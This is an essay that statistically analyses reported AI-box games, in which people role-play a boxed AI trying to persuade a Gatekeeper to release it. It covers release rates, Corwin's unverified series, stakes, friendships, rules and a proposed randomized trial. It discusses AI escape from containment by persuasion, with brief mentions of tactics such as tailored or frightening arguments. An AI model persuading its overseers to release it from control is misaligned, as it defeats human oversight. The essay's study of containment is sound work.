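The results for D. Alex's hold, datawitch's release and the game that ended with the nanobots are all based on the loser's account. The weakest entries in the table are the four based on the winner's account: Tuxedage's two later releases, his win over Fjoelsvider and MixedNuts's second win.

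The doubtful games don't contain most of the releases, and leaving them out should give about the same release rate. Without the four games that rest on the winner's word, there are six releases in 16 games (38%). If we keep only games confirmed by both players, a third party or a log, there are five in 13 (also 38%).

### The release rates

The rate varies more between players than between grades of evidence.

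| AI player | Releases | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Tuxedage | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| All others | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% to 60% |
| Everyone | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |

The last column shows the range of underlying release rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Suppose Yudkowsky had the same chance of release in every game. If that chance were 15%, he would get three or more releases in five games about 2.5% of the time. If it were 95%, he would get three or fewer about as often. The interval runs from 15% to 95%, so his five games are compatible with an AI player who usually fails and with one who almost always succeeds.

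The intervals for the first three rows overlap heavily, so these numbers can't establish that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage were better at the game than the others, though they may well have been.

The calculation also assumes that the number of games was fixed in advance, but Yudkowsky stopped because he had started to lose. His final win rate therefore depends on when he stopped. It was 100% after three games, 75% after four and 60% after five, his last.

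### Justin Corwin's 26 games

The series reported on the SL4 mailing list in July 2002 could change the total more than any other evidence. LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* attributes a series of 26 games to Justin Corwin, which is almost certainly the one people remembered from SL4. Corwin's games had no time limit, and he approached the Gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers had come to him.

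The page gives no exact number of releases and says only that Yudkowsky and Corwin both got out on "many - but not all" occasions. The reader who recalled the series in 2013 remembered one Gatekeeper refusing and thought all the others had let the AI out. If that memory is right, there were 25 releases in 26 games.

Adding Corwin's games to the table would give 33 releases in 46 games and raise the overall rate from 40% to 72%. The rate for players other than Yudkowsky and Tuxedage would rise from 22% to 77% (27 in 35), making them the most successful group instead of the least. If Corwin got out only half the time, the overall rate would be 46% (21 in 46).

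Any estimate of how often the AI gets out depends mostly on whether one believes a single player's report about his games against unnamed Gatekeepers. The main count excludes this series because the result of each game is unknown. Even with an exact number, adding the series would be a poor idea, because more than half of the total would come from one man playing people he had picked, none of whom is known to have confirmed his report.

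The pace is also a little odd. If Corwin played the whole series between Yudkowsky's announcement and the end of July, he averaged about one game a day. That is possible if the games were short, or he may have played some earlier without telling the list.

### Repeat players

The interval for all 20 games treats them as independent, like 20 tosses of one coin. This makes it too narrow, because Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played the AI in 11 of the 20 games and won six of the eight that ended in release.

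Games by the same player are not independent. A persuasive player is persuasive every time and can reuse an approach that worked. Mistakes can carry over too. Tuxedage's first anonymous Gatekeeper prepared by reading his earlier reports, so one game affected the result of another. A sixth game by Yudkowsky would have been more evidence about his own ability, but very little evidence about whether anyone else could win as the AI.

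The pooled rate also depends on who plays most. If Tuxedage had played 60 games instead of six and still won half of them, the overall rate would have moved to 47% (35 in 74), even with the same game and the same other players.

One way around this is to count people instead of games. The table has 11 AI players, if we treat MixedNuts's unknown opponent as a separate person. Four of them (Yudkowsky, Tuxedage, pinkgothic and Ra) got out at least once, which is 36%, with an interval of 11% to 69%. The average of the 11 players' individual release rates is 28%. Counting only each player's first known game gives three releases in 11, or 27%, because Tuxedage lost his first.

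These figures are probably a better guide than 40% to how someone new to the game would do as the AI. They are still too high, because most people who think they would be hopeless in that role never try it.

### The argument that five games are enough

Some of Yudkowsky's readers have argued that his record is statistically significant. One granted that five games is a small number, but pointed out that most people would have expected Gatekeepers to fail perhaps only 1% of the time. At that rate, his results would be very unlikely.

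The arithmetic is right. If each Gatekeeper independently had a 1% chance of releasing the AI, the probability of exactly three releases in five games would be 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², since there are ten ways to choose which three games end in a release. Adding the chances of four and five releases brings the total to 0.00000985, or about one in 100,000.

This refutes one specific claim, that Yudkowsky had a 1% chance of getting past each person he played. Many people would have made that claim in 2002. One reader remembered hearing about the games beforehand and wrongly predicting, with high confidence, that nobody would let Yudkowsky out.

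The result is much weaker evidence against a more cautious sceptic. If the chance of a release in each game was 10%, a set of five games would include three or more releases about once in 117 times. At 20%, this would happen about once in 17 times, which is unusual but not absurd. Someone who expected Yudkowsky to fail four times out of five doesn't have to change their mind much.

The calculation also doesn't apply to Gatekeepers in general, because the five weren't a random sample. They had sought out Yudkowsky or argued with him, and he decided whom to play. Three of them might have been unusually easy to persuade and the other two immovable, in which case no individual had a chance anywhere near 60% of letting the AI out. A person who says "I would hold 99% of the time" is making a claim about themselves, so Russell's defeat doesn't refute it, though it does show that sincere confidence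 of this kind is sometimes misplaced.

The figure of one in 100,000 is only the chance of a lucky run, assuming that the reports are accurate and that every release was sincere. It is easy to misread as the odds against every innocent explanation, but the calculation does not rule out that the first three Gatekeepers let the AI out to publicise the danger. For a reader who initially gives that explanation a 1% chance, it is a thousand times more likely than the lucky run.

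The same reader thought the games were better evidence than ordinary anecdotes because people knew about them before the results came in. Public notice helps a great deal, since a player who has announced a game can't quietly drop it, but the last three of the five games seem to have begun without any. On the forum where Byzantine Laser asked about the games, Arenamontanus wanted somebody to repeat them properly and publish a paper, so that academics could cite them as more than an anecdote.

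### Games missing from the count

Nobody keeps a register of AI-box games, so the table contains only those that somebody reported. Releases are probably overrepresented, because they are surprising and make good stories, while a hold is what most people expect and there is often little to say about it.

One of the commenters on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* whose wins had gone unrecorded called this publication bias. We know about the Gatekeeper's win in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* only because the losing player wrote about it.

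Other games have been mentioned, but their results are unknown. These include that player's planned second game, the rest of the series that lessdazed announced in *AI Box Role Plays*, and games with at least two Gatekeepers that another player said were in progress.

Tuxedage's remark about "many many" games, made under his September 2013 post, also suggests that holds are missing from the table, which by then lists only three games in which someone other than him or Yudkowsky played the AI. He may have been exaggerating, but he followed the game closely and talked to other players in the LessWrong chat channel, so he probably knew of holds that nobody wrote up. Although he had just got out in one of his own two games as the AI, he advised Gatekeepers in the same post that they should win by default and that any exception was "a statistical anomaly".

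Unreported holds could easily bring the release rate down from the table's 40% to 10% or 20%, but they are very unlikely to bring it down to 1%. If the true rate were 10%, we would expect eight releases from 80 games, so about 60 holds would be missing from the table. That is quite believable over more than 20 years, given how casually people mention their wins. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect eight releases from 800 games, so 780 holds would be missing. At two hours each, that is at least 1,560 hours of play that left no trace.

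This correction matters least for Yudkowsky's own games, since he disclosed both of his losses and nobody has suggested that he played a sixth.

Wins by the AI player can also go unreported. The Gatekeeper may be embarrassed, the AI player may want to protect a method, and the rules let both keep almost everything secret. Tuxedage had "tried really hard" to find a win by anyone except Yudkowsky, but he missed one and learned of it only because a reader knew about it. That reader estimated a chance of about 50% that there had been yet another unrecorded win before Tuxedage's.

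Other releases nearly went unrecorded in the same way. The only public record of the DEA7TH game is a line added to an old comment. Yudkowsky disclosed Shulman's release in *Shut up and do the impossible!* but never added it to his website. datawitch wrote up the 2024 game only out of a vague sense that publishing such results was good.

Among the missing games, holds are probably much more common than releases. Under the rules, a Gatekeeper who loses is supposed to announce it, but one who wins has usually learned nothing surprising and has no reason to post. The true release rate is therefore more likely to be below 40% than above it, unless Corwin's series was as people remember it.

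### Two secondhand summaries

Passing mentions of the games tend to give a single figure. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reports that the AI "seems to win about half the time", citing Yudkowsky's rules page and RationalWiki's article. Its author looked up the games in July 2023.

Neither source gives the figure "about half". The rules page lists two games and two releases. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* counts five games by Yudkowsky, with two wins in 2002, then one win and two losses in a later round, for three releases in five. "About half" is a fair rounding of 60% when there are only five games, and it is not far from the 40% in the table.

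The essay presents 50% as the success rate when one AI safety researcher plays another, and then treats it as a measure of Yudkowsky's skill at talking himself out of a box. The figure comes only from Yudkowsky's five games, so it can't be used to judge how researchers do in general. Most of the other known players were not AI safety researchers. Even for Yudkowsky, the interval is so wide that 50% is little better than a guess.

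In the second summary, *AI in a Box Experiment*, Stephen instead writes that people ran more games after the first two, and that the Gatekeepers won about 60% of the games. He gives no source. In Yudkowsky's five games, the Gatekeepers won 40% and the AI won 60%, so the most likely explanation is that Stephen swapped the two figures.

Oddly, his figure exactly matches the table, where Gatekeepers held in 12 of 20 games. The rest of his post suggests that he didn't make a similar count himself. He mentions no AI player except Yudkowsky, and he wrongly treats the three Gatekeepers who played for larger sums as one person who played three times.

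## Whether money, players or rules explain the results

Yudkowsky persuaded three Gatekeepers in a row to release him, then lost to the next two. The Gatekeepers had far more money at stake by then, which may explain the losses, but they were also different people with different reasons for playing. Later players changed the rules as well.

### Shulman's argument about stakes

Shulman thinks the money made the difference. In his view, Yudkowsky did well a few times at low stakes and failed at high stakes. Shulman counts his own game among the low-stakes ones, even though he stood to lose a large sum and released the AI, because he went in intending to be indifferent to the money. He suspects that Wallace and D. Alex cared about it more than he did. He later told Yudkowsky that he couldn't win against anyone with "a meaningful outside-of-game motive to win", whether for money or status.

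A LessWrong reader argued that a bet might matter because it gives the Gatekeeper a reason to refuse that no argument about an imaginary world can remove. Without a bet, the Gatekeeper has no reason left to refuse once the AI player shows that a release would be best for the people in the story.

Yudkowsky won release in both of his games for small sums and in one of his three games for large sums. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, gives the probability that luck alone would favour the small-stakes games at least this much. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five games end in release, and three of them include both small-stakes games, so the one-sided probability is 0.3.

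If Shulman's game moves to the low group, all three games in that group end in release and neither of the other two does. Only one of the ten possible arrangements gives this result, so the probability falls to 0.1. No grouping of five games with three releases can give a lower probability, so none could reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The 0.1 also overstates the evidence, because Shulman explained his indifference to the money after everyone knew the result, and moving his game to the small-stakes group removes the only exception. Suppose that stakes made no difference, but that we would always move one large-stakes release if the Gatekeeper said he hadn't cared about the money. Whenever both small-stakes games ended in a release, exactly one large-stakes release would be left to move. That happens in three of the ten possible arrangements, so we would get a perfect split by luck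 30% of the time, and the figure should again be 0.3.

Sorting the games by what Gatekeepers say about their motives has a further problem. Wallace, who kept the AI in the box, also said he hadn't been thinking about the money. If Shulman's statement moves his game to the low group, Wallace's should move too. This leaves only D. Alex in the high group, and he has said nothing about how he felt.

The table shows the results for these groupings and for two wider ones. In the last two rows, any amount over $100 counts as large, and a game with no known money counts as small.

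| Games included | Releases at small or no stakes | Releases at large stakes | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, by sum | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.30 |
| Yudkowsky's, with Shulman moved | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.10 |
| Yudkowsky's, with Shulman and Wallace moved | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0.40 |
| Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's as AI, where the stakes are known | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.17 |
| Everyone's, where the stakes are known | 5 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 0.35 |

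The difference in every row is in the direction Shulman predicts, but none is strong evidence. The fourth row also depends on how much money was at stake in Tuxedage's two later wins, against DEA7TH and a second anonymous Gatekeeper. If they played for little or nothing, the row becomes five wins in six games against one in five, with a probability of 0.07. But after his September losses, Tuxedage was asking $3,000 to play and another $3,000 for a win. If both Gatekeepers paid that, the row becomes three wins in four games against three in seven, and the probability rises to 0.35.

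Yudkowsky's stakes also rose over time, so anything else that changed in that period could have produced the same pattern. He may have got worse, or word of his wins may have attracted more stubborn opponents. He also stopped because he was losing, so his record was bound to end in losses, and his last games happened to be the ones for large sums.

Money can affect the AI player too. Yudkowsky admits in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that the money tempted him, and one reader replied with advice from Benjamin Franklin. If two equally good players play for a considerable sum, Franklin wrote, "he that loves money most shall lose", because anxiety about the result confuses him. On that view, Yudkowsky might have lost the last two games because he wanted the money, even if the Gatekeepers had forgotten about it.

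### What the money does to a Gatekeeper

"Stakes" covers three arrangements that affect the Gatekeeper in different ways.

The first is the handicap, which the AI player pays the Gatekeeper for refusing to let the AI out. The payment rewards refusal, but $10 or $20 is little for two hours' work. Russell and McFadzean both gave it up by letting the AI out.

In the second arrangement, the Gatekeeper pays a prize if they release the AI. An economist would call this the same incentive as a handicap of equal size, since either way the Gatekeeper ends up poorer by releasing the AI than by keeping it in the box. But most people mind losing $500 more than failing to win it, and the prizes have been much larger than the handicaps. Gatekeepers playing under this arrangement released the AI in two of six games (Shulman's and SoundLogic's).

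The third is a fee, which the Gatekeeper pays whatever happens, so it gives them no reason to prefer either result. SoundLogic, Alexei and the first anonymous Gatekeeper each paid one to play Tuxedage, on top of a possible prize. The fee did affect who played, because Tuxedage took the highest bidders, who were presumably richer, more curious or surer of winning than the people they outbid. Having paid for an experience, they also had a reason to take part properly instead of stonewalling for two hours. No known game had a fee without a prize, so the effect of the fee can't be separated from that of the prize.

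Gatekeepers with no known money at stake released the AI in only two of eight games. If an outside motive were Gatekeepers' main protection, these games should have been the easiest for the AI player to win. But most of these games had inexperienced AI players, and Shulman was talking about Yudkowsky in particular. Some of these Gatekeepers may also have cared about status, which Shulman counts as an outside motive.

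Status doesn't fully explain the results either. MixedNuts was playing for bragging rights and Alexei had publicly called the earlier releases "weak sauce", and both kept the AI in the box. But SoundLogic had an unbeaten record to protect and let the AI out, while the anonymous Gatekeeper kept it in even though almost nobody would know who had won.

Money may influence Gatekeepers mainly before the game begins. Alexei recalled that once he had staked his money, he "started thinking a lot more seriously" about how the AI might win and how to defend himself. He then spent a week and a half studying the rules and negotiating a change to them. If that is typical, money could be the reason Gatekeepers won even if they truthfully say they never thought about it during the game.

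The size of a bet can also overstate the loss a Gatekeeper would feel. The winnings in Tuxedage's three paid games were to go to MIRI, and a Gatekeeper who approves of MIRI may see the payment as a donation. Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers had proposed the bets themselves, and he thought people who hadn't done so would be much less willing to lose the money. One version of the rules, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong thread *AI-box experiment*, allows the AI player to reduce the wager after the game, so a Gatekeeper who expects a reduction has less to fear from a large bet.

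In *AI Box Role Plays*, a would-be AI player estimated their chance of a release at about 20% but would not play for much money, because "large wagers at appropriate odds" would distort the Gatekeeper's motives. At a 20% chance, a fair bet has the Gatekeeper risking four dollars to win one. A fair bet becomes more lopsided as a release becomes less likely, which gives the Gatekeeper more reason to ignore everything the AI player says. The Gatekeepers who offered ten to one after datawitch's loss proposed an extreme case of this. One reader thought anything that worked against such a bet would look like an investment pitch, since that is what usually gets people to move so much money.

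It isn't clear which arrangement comes closest to a real guard's situation. Some readers thought playing for no money was the most realistic, because the Gatekeeper could then decide purely on what was best in the story. Others pointed out that a real guard would have an enormous amount to lose. Shulman agreed but called this "something of a two-edged sword", because a real AI could also offer real benefits. The rules forbid the AI player from offering the Gatekeeper anything real, so every prize has given the Gatekeeper a reason to keep the AI in the box.

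### Whether the Gatekeepers were different kinds of people

Nearly every Gatekeeper whose opinion is on record expected to beat a human opponent, whether they later won or lost. Their beliefs about a superhuman AI varied much more. The table lists the five Gatekeepers who gave figures for both before playing.

| Gatekeeper | Chance of losing to this player | Chance of losing to a superhuman or question-answering AI | Result |
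|---|---|---|---|
| Tarwedge | 0% | 25% | Release |
| SoundLogic | 1%, or 10% after hearing stories | 30% | Release |
| Anonymous (Tuxedage's first) | Under 1% | 50% | Hold |
| Normal_Anomaly | Under 20%, for any human | Under 70% | Hold |
| Alexei | 2% | 99% | Hold |

Of the four players who gave exact figures, the two who released the AI had given a real AI the lowest chances of succeeding. Normal_Anomaly is left out here because he gave only an upper limit. McFadzean also fits this pattern, since he couldn't imagine even a transhuman AI persuading him. Perhaps people who take a persuasive AI seriously prepare better, as Alexei did. But datawitch was already certain that a superintelligence could get out and still lost to Ra, while Wallace kept the AI in and later expressed roughly McFadzean's view. By chance alone, one time in six, the two lowest of the four figures would belong to the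 two players who released the AI.

Curiosity is a more natural explanation for a release, but curious Gatekeepers have both given in and held out. Shulman, who wanted to see the methods, and SoundLogic, who wanted to fill a gap in his knowledge, let the AI out. Three others held out: Wallace played to find out what would happen, Alexei wanted to know whether he was underestimating how convincing people could be, and the first anonymous Gatekeeper wanted to understand why anyone had ever lost. A reader of Tuxedage's September report remarked that people who aren't curious are unlikely to play, much less pay to. If so, there are hardly any incurious Gatekeepers to compare with the curious ones.

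Concern about AI risk could give a Gatekeeper a reason to guard the box carefully, but it could also lead them to fake a defeat for publicity or be moved by arguments about the fate of humanity. One of the same readers described an AI player presenting a careful selection of frightening possibilities, which the "typical" LessWrong member would weight by probability and add up before opening the door. The reader thought a less sophisticated person would ignore them.

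Tuxedage expected something similar to work on Alexei, a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare) with strong feelings about AI safety. Tuxedage thought these traits would bring him "an easy victory", but he lost. Gatekeepers' views on when advanced AI will arrive don't predict the results either. The first anonymous Gatekeeper, who put the chance of human-level AI this century at 5% to 10%, kept the AI in the box, and so did Alexei, who said 80%. SoundLogic, who said 40%, released it. If the remembered details of Corwin's series are right, people from outside the community gave in even more readily than its members.

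### Friends, experience and earlier reports

How well the players knew each other separates wins from losses better than anything else. In the main count of 20 games, which leaves out Corwin's series, Ra and pinkgothic were the only people other than Yudkowsky and Tuxedage to win as the AI. Ra lived with their opponent, datawitch, and pinkgothic had been writing stories with theirs, Tarwedge, for years. The AI lost all seven of the other games in which someone else played it, and as far as anyone has said, the players in those games were not close. If the two wins had fallen at random among these nine games, both would have landed in the games between close players only once in 36 times.

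Tuxedage warned in 2013 against playing with friends, because an AI player who knows the Gatekeeper can tailor arguments better and gets more sympathy. After losing to Alexei, he was less sure and thought that knowing the other player might be "a mutual handicap".

The figure of one in 36 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from searching through many possible explanations after the results were in. Testing ten unrelated factors that had no effect would give about a one in four chance of at least one match this good. The figure also leaves out a game that a reader mentioned under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, in which he beat a friend "with ease" in about 2015. Adding that game changes the figure to one in 15.

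The same reader suggested why friendship might protect a Gatekeeper. He and his friend had played under "an implicit set of norms", although the official rules free the AI player from ethical limits. He would not have given a stranger with something to prove the same chance to be cruel to him for two hours. A friend may know the Gatekeeper's weaknesses but be unwilling to exploit them. Ra and pinkgothic also played without money, so these two releases fit Shulman's theory just as well as a theory about friendship.

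AI players got out in three of 11 first games and five of nine later ones, but this difference may not mean that experience helps. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played all nine later games, and people who are good at the game may be more likely to continue. Neither man improved steadily. Yudkowsky won his first three games and lost the next two. Tuxedage thought he played better against Alexei than in his previous two games, after much more preparation, but Alexei still didn't let him out.

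Preparation fits the results a little better. Double had one plan, MileyCyrus was hardly trying, and the AI player who lost to the bureaucratic Gatekeeper ran out of time on details that a script might have settled. pinkgothic had planned an order of arguments, and Tuxedage had 30 to 40 approaches ready for SoundLogic. But Tuxedage had also prepared for Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper, and he lost to both.

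Those two Gatekeepers had also prepared, using what Tuxedage had published. Their results are the best evidence that knowledge of earlier games protects a Gatekeeper. The anonymous one guessed the techniques Tuxedage was saving for the end, which depended on surprise. Knowing only that somebody else had lost seems to help less. McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI, and SoundLogic had heard stories about Tuxedage, but both still lost.

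After these defeats, Tuxedage expected the odds to be heavily against him in any future game, because intelligent Gatekeepers could now guess or at least recognise his tactics. He then reported two more wins. Perhaps the later Gatekeepers hadn't read his posts, or he had thought of something new. Alexei and the anonymous player, who beat him, had also offered the most money, and they played him when he had just won and was overconfident. Two losses are too few to show which of these factors caused them.

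### Whether the rules made the difference

The Tuxedage rules require the Gatekeeper to read, reply and pay attention. AI players got out in two of the five games that used or apparently used these rules, and in one of the six played under the standard rules. Tuxedage intended his rules to help the AI player, but if they made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in that direction 42% of the time. Tuxedage himself also played the AI in three of the five games.

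Forced engagement isn't necessary for a release. Russell and McFadzean lost before anyone had written rules about engagement, and datawitch lost under the standard rules. Forced engagement doesn't prevent stalling either. The bureaucratic Gatekeeper in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* read everything and answered with one procedural obstacle after another, which the Tuxedage rules would also have allowed. Tarwedge tried to run down the clock with questions under those rules and still gave in. The duty to reply would matter most against a Gatekeeper who typed "k" for two hours, but no Gatekeeper is reported to have won that way.

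Overtime has a much clearer effect on the count. McFadzean and datawitch both released the AI after about four hours, so each would have won if play had stopped at two. Tarwedge would have won by two minutes if his players had enforced their deadline. A strict limit would have turned two or three of the eight releases into holds, lowering the overall release rate from 40% to 30% or 25%. It might have changed more results, since the lengths of the other five games that ended in release are unknown. But an AI player who knew that time would run out would have used the first two hours differently and might have won sooner.

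A Gatekeeper wouldn't necessarily give in if the AI player had more time. MixedNuts apparently lasted six hours and the first anonymous Gatekeeper lasted five. Gatekeepers choose whether to stay, so games mostly run over when the conversation has already caught their interest. A long game may therefore be a sign that persuasion is working as well as a cause of it.

Corwin had no time limit and reportedly got out often, but his series doesn't settle the question, because his results could reflect how he found his Gatekeepers. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* notes that he approached them himself, and people who agree to a stranger's odd request may be more obliging than those who volunteer to prove a point.

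In one game the Gatekeeper, Alexei, had the power to decide what was true in the story instead of the AI player, and he kept the AI in the box. The first anonymous Gatekeeper faced the same AI player for the same money without that power, and he also kept the AI in. These two games are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, and the rule made no difference to the result. Perhaps each man still needed the defence he chose, since Alexei had prepared to use his power and the other had prepared to steer the conversation.

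The backstory also mattered in games where nobody had changed the rule. Normal_Anomaly's decision depended on facts that the players had not settled, and pinkgothic's setting implied that the AI's makers were competent. However, under Yudkowsky's rules a Gatekeeper can accept every invented fact and still answer, "I'm not letting you out." Controlling the backstory helps the AI player only against a Gatekeeper who thinks, as Alexei did, that the right facts would oblige them to open the box.

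In every reported game, one Gatekeeper has had sole power over the box and couldn't get advice from real friends. Because these rules didn't vary, they can't explain why some Gatekeepers gave in and others didn't, but they may raise the release rate in all the games. One reader said he would answer many of a real AI's suggestions by offering to think overnight and ask "some other smart people". In the game, the AI player can simply say that the night has passed, and the Gatekeeper has nobody to ask. Yudkowsky listed committees of Gatekeepers as a possible variant in 2002, and readers have since suggested compulsory delays and hidden second guards. No reported game has used any of these variants.

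### What players think would have happened

Several players have said how their games would have gone under other conditions. Alexei credited his win to the rule change, the anonymous Gatekeeper credited his to Tuxedage's earlier reports, and Tuxedage partly blamed the lack of overtime for his loss to Alexei. SoundLogic and datawitch didn't think that rule changes had affected their games.

The two winners' statements deserve more weight than Tuxedage's, because people don't usually volunteer that they nearly lost. Tuxedage wrote that he refused to use the rule change as an excuse, but his claim about overtime makes a defeat look less deserved.

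However, even a sincere player has seen only one version of the game. Alexei had just learned that he was bad at predicting what would persuade him. His claim that he would certainly have lost under other rules is another such prediction, made a few hours or days after an experience that impressed him. Such statements are useful for choosing what to test but can't replace testing.

### A trial that would separate the explanations

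The reported games can't show whether money, players or rules explain the results, because these changed together and the players chose them. A better trial would recruit people who agreed to play under any of the conditions, then assign the conditions at random.

Randomly varying three conditions across games would cover the main disputes. The Gatekeeper would lose either $500 or nothing for releasing the AI. Play would stop at two hours or continue for as long as the Gatekeeper liked. Either the AI player or the Gatekeeper would control the backstory. If seven AI players each played all eight combinations once, in random order and against a new Gatekeeper each time, there would be 56 games. Each condition would divide the games into two groups of 28, with the same AI players in both and the other two conditions evenly balanced.

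A trial of this size would be enough to detect a large effect. If the true release rate were 60% in one condition and 20% in the other, the trial would have about an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 0.05 level. Detecting a difference between 40% and 20% with the same reliability would require about 180 games.

The organisers could give every Gatekeeper $500 at the start, so nobody would need to be rich or unusually keen to take part. Those in the high-stakes group would return the money to the organisers if they released the AI, which would avoid the complication of paying a charity they liked. Alexei's experience suggests telling Gatekeepers about the stakes a week ahead, so they have time to prepare. If the organisers told them only as the game began, the trial would measure only the effect of money during the conversation.

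Players would be matched at random with strangers, since friendship might matter more than the rules. Before the game, each Gatekeeper would privately state how likely they thought a release was, what they believed about a superhuman AI, how much they cared about $500 and why they wanted to play. The public interview that Finney proposed would give the Gatekeeper an audience to impress, and Shulman thinks such a motive could decide the game. It would be worth testing the interviews separately by assigning them to Gatekeepers at random.

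The organisers would publish the full list of games before the first one, with a definition of a release and the comparisons they planned to make. They would have to report a result for every game on the list, including uneventful games in which the Gatekeeper held out, concessions and games that never took place. They would have to decide in advance how to count a game in which the Gatekeeper gives in two minutes late. An independent reader could check the logs without publishing them. Players would reveal nothing until the series was over, so that later Gatekeepers couldn't prepare by reading about earlier games.

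Finding the AI players would probably be the hardest part. Each would have to play eight games, but Yudkowsky stopped after five and Tuxedage has reported only six. Both men found losing painful, and Yudkowsky doubted that his Gatekeepers had understood what they were agreeing to. The organisers would therefore have to explain the likely strain to both sides and let anyone withdraw. They would report withdrawals separately instead of counting them as releases or holds.
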